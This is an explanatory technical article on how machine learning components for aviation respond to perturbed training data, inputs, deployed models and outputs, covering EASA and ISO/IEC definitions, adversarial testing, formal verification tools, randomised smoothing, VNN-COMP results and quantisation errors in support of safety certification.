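# Stability of machine learning models under changes to training data and changes to inputs, and what safety certification requires

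## Where a machine learning component can be disturbed

A machine learning component is software that gets its behaviour from examples. A programmer writes a learning algorithm and runs it on data, and the algorithm produces a function from inputs to outputs. The function might map camera images to the position of a runway, or vibration readings to a warning that a bearing will soon fail. In supervised learning, the most familiar kind, each example pairs an input with the output the function should give.

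Annotators mislabel images, sensors pick up noise, and a model developed on a large computer may later run with less precise arithmetic on board an aircraft. A company seeking certification, an authority's formal approval of a product, has to show how much such disturbances (perturbations, in the technical literature) matter. Sometimes it can offer a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that an output stays the same, or within bounds, under every perturbation of a stated kind and size. Otherwise it relies on tests and statistics. Perturbations can enter at several places, and both kinds of evidence concern perturbations that enter at a particular place.

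### From data set to output

The training data S is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). A learning algorithm A takes S and produces a trained model f = A(S). Engineers then convert f into an inference model, which suits the hardware it will run on. In operation, the inference model receives an input x and returns an output. If the conversion went well, this output equals f(x) to within a tolerance the engineers fixed beforehand.

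S → A → f = A(S) → inference model → f(x)

A stands for the whole training procedure, including its optimiser, its settings and the starting values of the model's parameters. Neural networks usually start from random values, so two training runs on the same S generally produce somewhat different models. Strictly, then, f = A(S, r), where r is the random seed. The *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), tells firms what the agency expects to ask of them. It lists changes to the data, random initialisation, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings as possible sources of instability in training.

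A perturbation can enter through the training set S, the input x, the stored model, or the output after the model has computed it.

The training set can be disturbed in the most ways. Someone may replace data points, noise may corrupt the recorded values, and annotators may assign the wrong labels. EASA's glossary uses the term "inlier" for a wrong value that falls within the plausible range and so looks like good data, such as a Fahrenheit temperature in a Celsius data set. An attacker can also corrupt the data deliberately, which is called poisoning. EASA's example is someone who gives an image recogniser many helicopter pictures labelled "aircraft". Whatever the cause, an error in the training set can affect every later output of the model.

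Noise in an input x affects the output for that x but does not change the model. ISO/IEC (2023), the two international bodies that jointly publish standards on neural network robustness, give the example of a medical scanner. Images of the same patient are never identical, because the patient shifts a little, the light in the room changes, or a processing step adds noise. Input changes can also be deliberate. In an evasion attack, an attacker looks for a small change to the input that produces a large change in the output.

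A camera can disturb both the training data and the inputs in operation. EASA counts it as a data error when developers gather training images with one camera and the aircraft later carries another, since each camera has its own bias. Even if neither set of images is noisy, the training data differ systematically from what the model will receive.

The stored model can change even if the data stay the same. ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft standard on statistical methods, cite the change of arithmetic that often comes with deployment and the reordering of numerical expressions. A hardware fault can also alter the model without warning by flipping a bit in memory. Guarantees about f may not hold for the altered model on the aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees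 still hold after the move from the development environment to the operational one.

Lastly, a faulty data link or careless rounding can corrupt the output before it reaches whatever acts on it. The rest of the system then receives a wrong number even though the input was clean and the model processed it correctly.

Developers put only part of the data they collect into S, the training set, from which the algorithm sets the model's parameters. They use a separate validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, so it also shapes the final model, though less directly. On the wide reading of A, a change to the validation data is therefore a change to what A receives. The test set is used only to assess the finished model, and for safety-related applications EASA expects it to share no data point with the other two sets. An error in the test set therefore distorts the assessment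 but does not change the model. Cima and colleagues add that developers who try several models on the same test set must control this carefully, or they invalidate the guarantees they hoped to get from it.

The loss measures how wrong a model is on one example, for instance by squaring the difference between the prediction and the recorded answer. Training is a search for parameters that make the loss over S small.

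The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions for which the developers declare the component fit, including altitudes, times of day, weather, and how these depend on one another. It determines which inputs are relevant and what size of perturbation is worth considering, because EASA wants the perturbations in a stability test to be representative of the ODD.

### A model with one parameter

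Four data points are enough to make the chain concrete. Let

S = {(1, 2.1), (2, 3.9), (3, 6.2), (4, 7.8)}

and let the candidate models be the straight lines through the origin, y = wx, so that there is a single parameter w to learn. The loss on a point is (y − wx)². The learning algorithm is least squares, which picks the w that minimises the sum of the four losses. At the minimum the derivative of that sum with respect to w is zero, so

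Σ x(y − wx) = 0, and therefore w = Σxy / Σx².

The numerator is 2.1 + 7.8 + 18.6 + 31.2 = 59.7. The denominator is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30. So w = 59.7/30 = 1.99.

The trained model is f(x) = 1.99x. Its errors on the four recorded values are 0.11, −0.08, 0.23 and −0.16, and their squares add up to 0.097. The number 1.99 is all that the algorithm has kept from the data. For x = 2.5, which was not in the data, the output is 4.975. A sensible ODD might be the interval from 1 to 4, since the data give no information about y outside it.

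Least squares has no random starting point, so these four pairs always give 1.99. A neural network lacks that convenience.

### The two questions

Most of the theory, and most of what authorities ask for under the name of stability, concerns perturbations of the training data S and of the input x. The questions about these two kinds of perturbation look similar when written down.

| | Training-data perturbation | Input perturbation |
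|---|---|---|
| Question | How far is A(S) from A(S′) when S′ is close to S? | How far is f(x) from f(x′) when x′ is close to x? |
| What changes | The data, and through the data the model | The input |
| What stays fixed | The learning algorithm, its settings and preferably its random seed | The trained model, down to the last parameter |
| What one measures | The distance between two functions | The distance between two outputs of one function |
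| In the four-point example | How far w moves from 1.99 | How far 1.99x moves |
| Cheapest experiment | Train twice and compare | Run the same model twice and compare |

Both questions are about whether a map sends nearby things to nearby things. In the training-set question, the map is the training procedure A, which maps data sets to functions. In the input question, it is the learned function f, which maps inputs to outputs. The formula for the input question contains neither A nor the training set S, so someone who has only f could answer it without knowing how f was trained. The training-set question makes no sense for that person, because they have no procedure to rerun.

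"Close" must be defined separately for data sets and for inputs. For data sets, it can mean that S and S′ differ in one point, in a given share of the labels, or by at most some amount of noise in the recorded values. For inputs, it is usually defined by a numerical distance, though it can also be defined by something like an angle of rotation.

The distance between two models is harder to define. Comparing their predictions, or their losses on a common set of inputs, is safer than comparing their parameters. Comparing parameters works well in the four-point example, where two lines with slopes w and w′ differ at x by |w − w′|·|x|, and so by at most 4|w − w′| on the interval from 1 to 4. But in a neural network, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the list of parameters and leaves the function exactly the same. Comparing predictions or losses still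 requires a choice between the average difference and the worst, since two models can agree closely on average and disagree on an image that matters. Uniform stability, the notion behind much of the mathematics, uses the worst case by bounding how much the loss on any example can change when one training point changes.

If both the training set S and the random seed change, an experimenter cannot tell from a single pair of runs how much of the difference between the two models comes from each change. To isolate the effect of changing S, the experimenter needs to keep the seed fixed or average over many seeds.

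For changes to inputs, the corresponding choice is which input x to start from. ISO/IEC call a robustness property local if it concerns the surroundings of one sample, for example that a picture correctly classified as a car keeps that label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. A global property holds over all possible inputs. Local properties are easier to specify and therefore more common, but a proof for one picture does not extend to other pictures.

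### Stability and robustness

In learning theory, the mathematical study of what learning procedures can guarantee, "stability" refers only to the effect of changes to the training data. An algorithm is stable if its result hardly depends on any single data point.

Standards bodies also use "stability" to describe how a model responds to changes in its inputs. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, on formal methods, defines it as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. The draft of Part 3, dated December 2025, defines it slightly differently, as the ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations of the input, which seems to make stability a property that a system either has or lacks rather than a matter of degree. Neither definition mentions training data, so a learning theorist and an engineer who works from ISO/IEC 24029 could both report that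 a system is stable without having established the same thing.

EASA uses the word in both senses and adds a qualifier. Stability of the learning algorithm means that the model it produces "does not change a lot" when someone perturbs the training set. Stability of the model means that input-output relations persist under small perturbations, and for this EASA gives a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

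A model is stable if, whenever two inputs lie within δ of each other, their outputs lie within ε of each other. An applicant can specify δ and ε, and an authority can check them. The definition of stability for the learning algorithm has no such numbers and uses only the phrase "a lot" for the amount of change. EASA's glossary also defines variance, a standard term in statistics, as error from sensitivity to small fluctuations in the training set, which is much the same phenomenon as instability in the learning algorithm.

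"Robustness" is messier. EASA's general definition is broad: the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions. For a machine learning component the agency then divides this into generalisation, which is good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set, and robustness in adverse conditions. The adverse conditions are

- singular points, where the mathematics ceases to be well-behaved;
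- edge cases, which are rare in one parameter of the ODD, and corner cases, which are rare in at least two at once;
- inputs from a different distribution than the training data;
- adversarial inputs.

The narrower sense of robustness, behaviour in adverse conditions, contrasts usefully with stability. The two still overlap, because EASA also wants applicants to check model stability at edge and corner cases. One sensible reading is that a stability test checks whether adding a little sensor noise to an image of a foggy runway changes the output, while a robustness test checks whether the component works despite the fog.

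*Machine Learning Robustness* (2024), a primer, defines robustness differently. Under its definition, a deployed model is robust if input variations within a specified domain do not reduce its predictive performance by more than a permitted tolerance, which is much smaller for a clinical tool than for a spam filter. Even ordinary sensor noise is therefore a matter of robustness. The primer also treats good generalisation as a prerequisite for robustness, whereas EASA treats it as one half of robustness.

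These definitions of robustness concern performance, while stability concerns the output. A model that gives the same wrong answer for x and x′ is stable at that point but performs badly there. Performance can also fall when no single input is perturbed. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describe a speech recogniser whose developers expected equal numbers of male and female speakers. If 80% of the actual speakers are men, overall performance may differ from what the developers measured. ISO/IEC count this as a robustness concern even though the recordings are as clean as before.

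### Where EASA's split comes from

EASA's distinction between algorithm and model goes back to a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. The project, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing guidance system as its example. The partners published 104 pages of the 135-page final report. When it was published, EASA described the report as a first major step in defining "learning assurance", its term for the activities meant to justify confidence in a component that learns from data.

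The CoDANN report is best known for its W-shaped development process. Conventional avionics development follows a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. The W-shaped process verifies the model twice. Developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it, then implement it on the target hardware and verify the resulting inference model separately. These steps follow the chain from S to f(x) quite closely.

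EASA refers applicants to section 6.4.1 of the 2020 report for perturbations during development, and gives the replacement of data points, additive noise and labelling errors as examples. The guidance on the trained model follows directly and has nearly the same wording, with "operational phase" in place of "development phase" and fluctuations in the input in place of fluctuations in the training set. EASA gives no reference for this guidance, though the similar wording suggests that the two passages have a common origin.

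According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a June 2026 successor to Issue 02 of the concept paper extends the agency's work to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. EASA is also aware that the vocabularies clash. In slides from May 2023, its *MLEAP Project* (2023), a research programme on methods for approving machine learning applications, included aligning the definitions in the concept paper, the two CoDANN reports and ISO/IEC 24029 in its work on robustness. The ISO/IEC draft of December 2025 still defines stability by changes to the input alone.

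## Input perturbations: testing and proving that a fixed model is stable

The least-squares model fitted to the four data points is f(x) = 1.99x. If a sensor reads an input of 3 as 3.1, the output rises from 5.97 to 6.169, a change of 1.99 × 0.1 = 0.199. The same reading error would change the output by the same amount at any other input, because in a linear model with one input the change depends only on the slope and the size of the error.

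A neural network is steep in some places and flat in others. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, which makes it roughly the steepest slope anywhere. For the linear model, L = 1.99. Anyone who knows L can check EASA's definition of model stability directly. Inputs within δ of each other give outputs within Lδ, so the model passes if Lδ is below the output tolerance. With a sensor error of up to 0.1, the linear model passes at a tolerance of 0.2 and fails at 0.19.

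For a large network, computing L exactly is very hard. Engineers can get an upper bound by multiplying the largest stretching factors of the successive layers, but this bound is usually far too high because the layers rarely all stretch the same input as much as they can. L also covers all inputs, so one steep region outside the ODD can make it too large to describe how the model behaves inside the ODD.

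Most work therefore concerns local properties. A classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if it gives every x′ within distance ε of x the same label as x. (This radius is δ in EASA's formula.) A model that outputs numbers must instead keep its output within a tolerance. The usual distance for images is the maximum norm, under which every pixel may change independently by up to ε.

Engineers can support a claim of local robustness by testing, by formal proof, or by randomised smoothing, which combines random sampling with a theorem.

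### Tests and attacks

The easiest check is to run the model on perturbed inputs and compare the outputs. For a sensor-noise test, engineers measure the real sensor's noise, add simulated noise of that size to recorded inputs, and count how often the output changes by more than the tolerance. A corruption test does the same with blur, fog, glare or a dirty lens, usually at several degrees of severity. The recorded inputs should come from all parts of the operational design domain (ODD), with a separate failure rate for each part. If one in twenty approaches is at dusk, a landing system that fails on 20% of them adds only one percentage point to its overall failure rate.

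Suppose a model is tested on n independent inputs drawn from the distribution it will face in operation, and it never fails. If its true failure probability were q, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which equals 5% when q ≈ 3/n. So 1,000 tests without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure probability below about 0.3%, and supporting one in a million takes about three million tests. Successive frames from one approach are too similar to count as independent, and tests in clear weather give no information about performance in fog.

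Random noise also rarely comes close to the worst case when a model has many inputs. Take a linear model with n inputs and weights that all have the same size w, and let each input move up or down by ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by about wε√n, but it moves by wεn if every direction matches the sign of its weight. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the worst case is about 388 times the typical one. A model can therefore pass any realistic number of random-noise tests and still fail on an input very close to one it handles correctly.

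Adversarial search looks for an input near x that makes the model fail. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, starts at a random point near x and computes the direction in which a small change to the input increases the model's error most. It takes a step in that direction, moves the point back if it has left the permitted neighbourhood, and repeats, often from many starting points. If the attack finds a failure, anyone can confirm it by running the model on that input. If it finds none, the search may just have been too weak.

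The annual competition for neural network verification tools gives an idea of how often that happens. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called SobolBox that samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation, and reports a property as true if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. Its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound. After allowing for rounding error, the organisers counted 437 of its 1,494 answers as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winning tool, which backs its positive answers with proofs, had no such errors.

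### Intervals, lines and splits

Formal verification tries to deal with all perturbations of a stated size at once. Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x),

where ReLU, a very common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. This is a network with one input and two hidden units. Suppose the sensor reads 1 and may be off by 0.1, so x lies in [0.9, 1.1].

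Interval bound propagation carries this interval through the network one operation at a time and keeps only the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2x − 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ReLU(2x − 1) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ReLU(x) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| f(x) | 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3 | 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 |

The result, [−0.3, 0.3], contains every possible output. But both units have positive inputs throughout the interval, so f(x) = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, and the true range is only [−0.1, 0.1]. The method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. An output of −0.3 would require x to be 0.9 in the first unit and 1.1 in the second. A Lipschitz bound computed layer by layer is too loose for the same reason. It adds the slopes 2 and 1 to get 3, though the slope of f is never steeper than 1.

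If the tolerance were 0.2, the network would be stable but interval propagation would fail to prove it, so a failed proof of this kind is not evidence of instability.

Linear relaxation fixes the flaw by keeping each bound as a linear function of x for as long as possible. On [0.9, 1.1] the two terms combine into x − 1 and the bound is exact. A unit whose input may be positive or negative is harder to bound. Suppose x ranges over [0, 1], so that z = 2x − 1 ranges over [−1, 1]. ReLU(z) has a kink at zero, and the method encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the end points and gives ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 = x, so f(x) ≤ x − x = 0. The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the bound is f(x) ≥ −x, which can be as low as −1. With α = ½ it is f(x) ≥ (x − ½) − x = −½. The true range is [−½, 0], so the bounds are exact with α = ½, while interval propagation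 returns [−1, 1].

A real network has thousands of such slopes to choose, and there may be no choice that gives tight enough bounds to prove the property. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into cases. If the tool had used α = 0 in the example, it could split the input range at x = ½, where the first unit switches on. The function is −x below ½ and x − 1 above it, so each half gives the range [−0.5, 0] without any relaxation. A large network needs many splits. The tool computes bounds for each case, discards the cases that already satisfy the property, and splits the rest again until it has resolved them all or runs out of time. There can be 2ᵏ cases if k units are undecided. Exact solvers face the same exponential growth because they represent each ReLU with a binary variable.

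α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, combines these steps. It tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, runs the bound calculations on a graphics processor, and uses branch-and-bound for what remains.

### Randomised smoothing

Verification tools need the network's weights and tend to struggle as networks grow. Randomised smoothing needs only the ability to run the model, but it replaces the model with a different one. Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x, does this many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. If f returns that label with probability p, and p is above ½, then g keeps the label for every x′ within Euclidean distance

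r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving from x to x′ shifts all the noisy copies, and the share with the winning label falls fastest if that label's region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. If a share p of the copies around x lies in the region, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After a shift of length r toward the boundary, the share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which falls to one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). For a region of any other shape with the same p, any shorter shift also leaves the winning label unchanged.

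Nobody knows p exactly, so the certificate is based on an estimate. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and for σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.23. Since the vote is already unanimous, a larger radius for the same σ and confidence would require more copies. The guarantee applies to g, not f, so an aircraft would have to run f on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of each input. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but p tends to fall because the copies are harder to recognise.

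An image of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours has 196,608 values. If all of them change equally, a radius of 0.64 allows each to move by 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a third of the smallest brightness step an ordinary 8-bit camera records (1/255, or 0.0039).

### What the tools can solve

VNN-COMP gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves the problem if it proves the property or produces a counterexample in time. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. That figure flatters the field a little, since 1,080 of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Without them the share is 92%. The results for individual benchmarks, from both tracks of the competition, vary much more:

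| Benchmark (2025) | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
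| VGG16, image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Verifying its properties once took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2025 time limit was 116 seconds.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the problems for the much smaller vision transformers allow every pixel to change by one grey level. The transformer benchmark also deliberately excludes images for which an attack succeeded or a simple linear relaxation was enough to prove stability, so the 62.5% is a share of the difficult cases and understates how often such models are provably stable.

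The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). An AI coding assistant wrote the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months under the direction of a team at Stony Brook University. SuperSimple, which only runs an attack and then tries linear relaxation, came ninth.

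An authority cannot take a verifier's answers as certain, because verifiers can have bugs and many of their proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the network computes with rounded numbers. The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers counted as wrong rose from 0 to 19 for the tool NNV, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN had none under either scoring. On one benchmark, α,β-CROWN was credited under strict scoring with counterexamples to all 50 properties and CORA with proofs of 18 of them, so at least one tool's results must be partly wrong.

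For 2026 the organisers changed the rule so that the input of a counterexample must meet the specification exactly. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a rival tool's proof. A more thorough remedy, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a longer-term goal, is to require tools to output their proofs so that another program can check them.

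### Runways, stresses and bearings

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, applied these methods to a runway detector in *Verification for Object Detection* (2024). They used 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles. A small convolutional network received each image at 256 × 256 pixels and returned the four coordinates of a box around the runway.

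A box can shift a little and still be useful, so the authors did not ask for identical outputs. They measured intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Boxes with areas of 6 and 9 that share an area of 1 score 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14. The detector counted as stable on an image if its box scored at least 0.5 against the correct box under every permitted perturbation. The best combination of methods proved stability for these shares of the boxes:

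| Perturbation | Smallest size listed | Middle size | Largest size listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise (0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0008) | 97.2% | 75.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness (0.004, 0.006, 0.008) | 94.4% | 86.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast (0.01, 0.02, 0.03) | 82.5% | 58.8% | 38.1% |

These shares depend on the method as well as on the detector. Propagating plain intervals through the network proved no boxes stable. With linear relaxation for the network but a cruder bound on the overlap score, the 97.2% in the table drops to 25.0%. The paper concludes that its toy model is unstable when the aircraft is too far from the runway, and cites an image where the lower bound on the score was 0.34. That bound shows only that the proof failed. Proving instability would require a perturbed image on which the detector actually fails.

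The perturbations are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of a grey level. A complete landing system would tolerate even less. In one proposed design, a second network finds the runway's corners inside the box. When Cohen and colleagues combined their results with earlier ones for such a network, in what they call a naive way, the white noise for which every case was provably stable fell from 0.0002 to 0.00000001.

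Attacks and proofs work better together. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) presents an Airbus research prototype that predicts stresses in an aircraft structure from the loads on it, replacing a slower calculation. The network has 216 inputs, 81 outputs and two hidden layers. The team checked local stability at 1,000 test points, using a projected gradient descent attack first, then linear relaxation for the points where the attack failed, and an exact solver for the rest. About 45% of the points were unstable, and the attack had found all of them, but the other two steps were needed to show that it had missed none. No point stayed undecided, because the network is small enough for an exact solver to finish. The team then tried to reduce the instability by training on perturbed data, which changes the learning procedure as well as the model.

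ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) is the project best known to regulators. EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace completed it in April 2023. They studied a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. The estimates are used for maintenance on the ground, so an error does not directly affect an aircraft in flight. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the partners showed on this network that formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, can help assess data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They also concluded that the tools must scale better before they can handle models with many inputs. In an announcement, EASA presents the work as relevant to the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model, but the achievements in the agency's summary concern the trained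 model and the data.

Beyond a demonstration, one of Collins's goals for the project was to propose formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance, a method an applicant may use to show that an objective is met (slides by Cofer, 2023). EASA's summary, however, recommends no specific method or tool.

Collins also contributed the aircraft-parts benchmark in the table above, which concerns the same kind of estimator. Some of its properties let between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Others require monotonicity, meaning that the estimate moves in the expected direction when certain inputs shift, or require the estimate to stay in a given range when the inputs do. In 2025, six of the seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 39 proofs and 23 counterexamples. Most tools therefore now perform equally well on networks of this size, though their results may have differed more when ForMuLA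 ended.

### Small neighbourhoods and real weather

Proving that a model is stable under changes of a fifth of a grey level to a few dozen chosen pictures does little to show that it will work when landing in rain. Such proofs cover only inputs near selected points, and the distances used to define "near" match real disturbances poorly. Fog changes every pixel by a large amount in a coordinated way. Proofs that use the maximum norm cover only tiny changes to each pixel, and a camera would never produce most of the patterns they cover.

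If engineers draw 1,000 points at random from the ODD and prove local robustness at each, the formula for clean test runs applies again. It gives 95% confidence that the model is locally robust on at least 99.7% of the ODD, weighted by how often the conditions occur. This is a stronger result than passing 1,000 ordinary tests, because each proof covers a whole neighbourhood of inputs, but the model could still lack local robustness on up to 0.3% of the ODD.

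Researchers have replaced pixel noise with perturbations that represent physical changes. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) shows how to do this for brightness with ordinary verification tools. It adds an input layer with one extra neuron, b, whose value the layer adds to every pixel. The tool then only has to bound b, and every pixel changes by the same amount. Contrast is harder because it multiplies the pixel values, and most tools are designed for linear operations. Verifying contrast changes requires a separate network for each image, and there is no immediate way to combine them with noise.

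Camera movement is harder still. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP covers indoor robots whose camera moves or turns slightly. Each problem gives the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take during the movement, and the tools must check every image between those limits. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems. However, the movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, many times smaller than those an aircraft's vibration would cause.

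A more promising approach puts a generator, a neural network that turns a few numbers into an image, in front of the model and verifies the two as one network. The LinearizeNN benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. A proof covers every image the generator can produce for a region of aircraft positions. In 2025, six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The guarantee applies only to generated images, and a real camera may produce images that the generator cannot.

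Some properties must hold across a whole input space, not just near a chosen point. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a neural safety certificate, a network meant to show that a controller keeps a system within safe limits, meets its conditions everywhere in a bounded state space. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems in 2025, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The systems have only two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. Low dimension matters because a verifier can divide the whole space into boxes and check them one at a time. Cutting each axis into a hundred slices gives ten billion boxes in five dimensions, and for the raw pixels of an image it gives more than any computer could check.

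Until recently, the competition's specification language could not express the requirement that a larger input always produce a larger output, because stating it means referring to two runs of the same network. Ladner and colleagues report that the language's 2026 successor can express this, and that it also handles properties of several networks and nonlinear conditions. Two new benchmarks based on ACAS Xu exist only in the new language, and one of them, judging by its name, is on monotonicity.

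The objection is therefore much weaker for components with few inputs, such as collision-avoidance logic, where proofs can cover large regions and sometimes the entire operating range. It still mostly applies to cameras. To prove anything useful about fog or a wet lens, someone would first have to build a generator for these effects, and then show by testing that it covers what the camera actually sees.

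## Perturbations of the deployed model and of its outputs

A proof about the trained model carries over to the inference model only if both compute the same function, and they rarely do. In the running example, hardware that stores weights in steps of 0.25 rounds the slope from 1.99 to 2.00, which changes the output at x = 3 from 5.97 to 6.00. On the operational design domain from 1 to 4, the two models differ by 0.01x, so by at most 0.04. Even this difference can matter, because a sensor error of 0.1 now moves the output by 0.2 instead of 0.199, which leaves no margin below the tolerance of 0.2.

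An implementation replicates a model description exactly if it returns the prescribed output for every input, and approximately if every output stays within a stated tolerance of the prescribed one. Cima and colleagues treat exact replication as the ideal, and they spend much of their second report explaining why engineers seldom achieve it.

### Conversion, rounding and pruning

Engineers usually export a model from the training software to a neutral file format, which the software on the target hardware then reads. The file lists operations such as convolutions but does not specify how to carry them out. The training and target software may treat edge cases differently, use different default values for the same parameter, or encode the input differently. The export also has to switch the model from training to operation. If dropout, a training technique that turns off units at random, stays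 on by mistake, the outputs will vary randomly.

Floating-point arithmetic causes subtler differences, because the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right in double precision, this expression equals 0, because the computer cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may change the order from run to run, so one model can return slightly different outputs for the same input. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs in exact real arithmetic and still fail to bound the outputs of the deployed network.

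Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, typically as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. For a range from α to β and n bits, the step is

s = (β − α)/(2ⁿ − 1).

Eight bits over the range from −1 to 1 give a step of 0.0078 and a rounding error of at most 0.0039. Values outside the range are clipped to the nearest end, so 1.5 becomes 1, an error of 0.5. Engineers know the weights in advance, but the values that pass between layers depend on the input. In static quantisation, they set the ranges for these values by running the network on a sample meant to be representative. If the sample has no images with a low sun, glare may later push values far out of range. A poorly chosen sample can therefore harm the inference model even after training has ended.

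Quantisation can help replication because integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided no sum overflows. Two machines can therefore produce identical outputs from an integer model even when their outputs from the floating-point original would differ.

Pruning removes weights or whole units that contribute little, usually in several rounds with some retraining after each. The retraining produces a new trained model, so proofs about the old one no longer apply. EASA therefore sends any optimisation that affects behaviour back to the learning process.

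### How rounding errors travel through layers

If ten layers each multiply their input by 1.99, an input of 1 produces 1.99¹⁰, or about 974. Quantising every 1.99 to 2.00 changes the output to 1,024, an error of about 50. If five of the layers instead multiply by 1.99 and the other five by 2.01, quantisation still changes every weight by 0.01, but five go up and five go down. The exact output is then about 1,023.87 and the quantised output is still 1,024, an error of about 0.13.

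*On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) gives a general bound for such errors. The bound is a sum with one term per layer, which is the size of the error in that layer's weights multiplied by the stretching factors of all the other layers and by the size of the input. It comes to about 50 for both chains because it depends only on the sizes of the errors and not on their signs. This is nearly exact for the first chain and about 400 times too high for the second.

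An error can also shrink or disappear as it passes through a network. A ReLU unit whose input stays negative outputs zero with or without the error, and a layer that shrinks its input also shrinks the error.

### Comparing the two models

The easiest check is to run both models on the test set and see whether their outputs for each input differ by more than a tolerance fixed beforehand. Overall scores can hide changes. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and quantisation corrects 20 of its mistakes but introduces 20 new ones. Accuracy stays at 95%, although 40 answers have changed. In their NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask for evidence that the trained model achieves the required performance, and for separate evidence that its executable equivalent does too.

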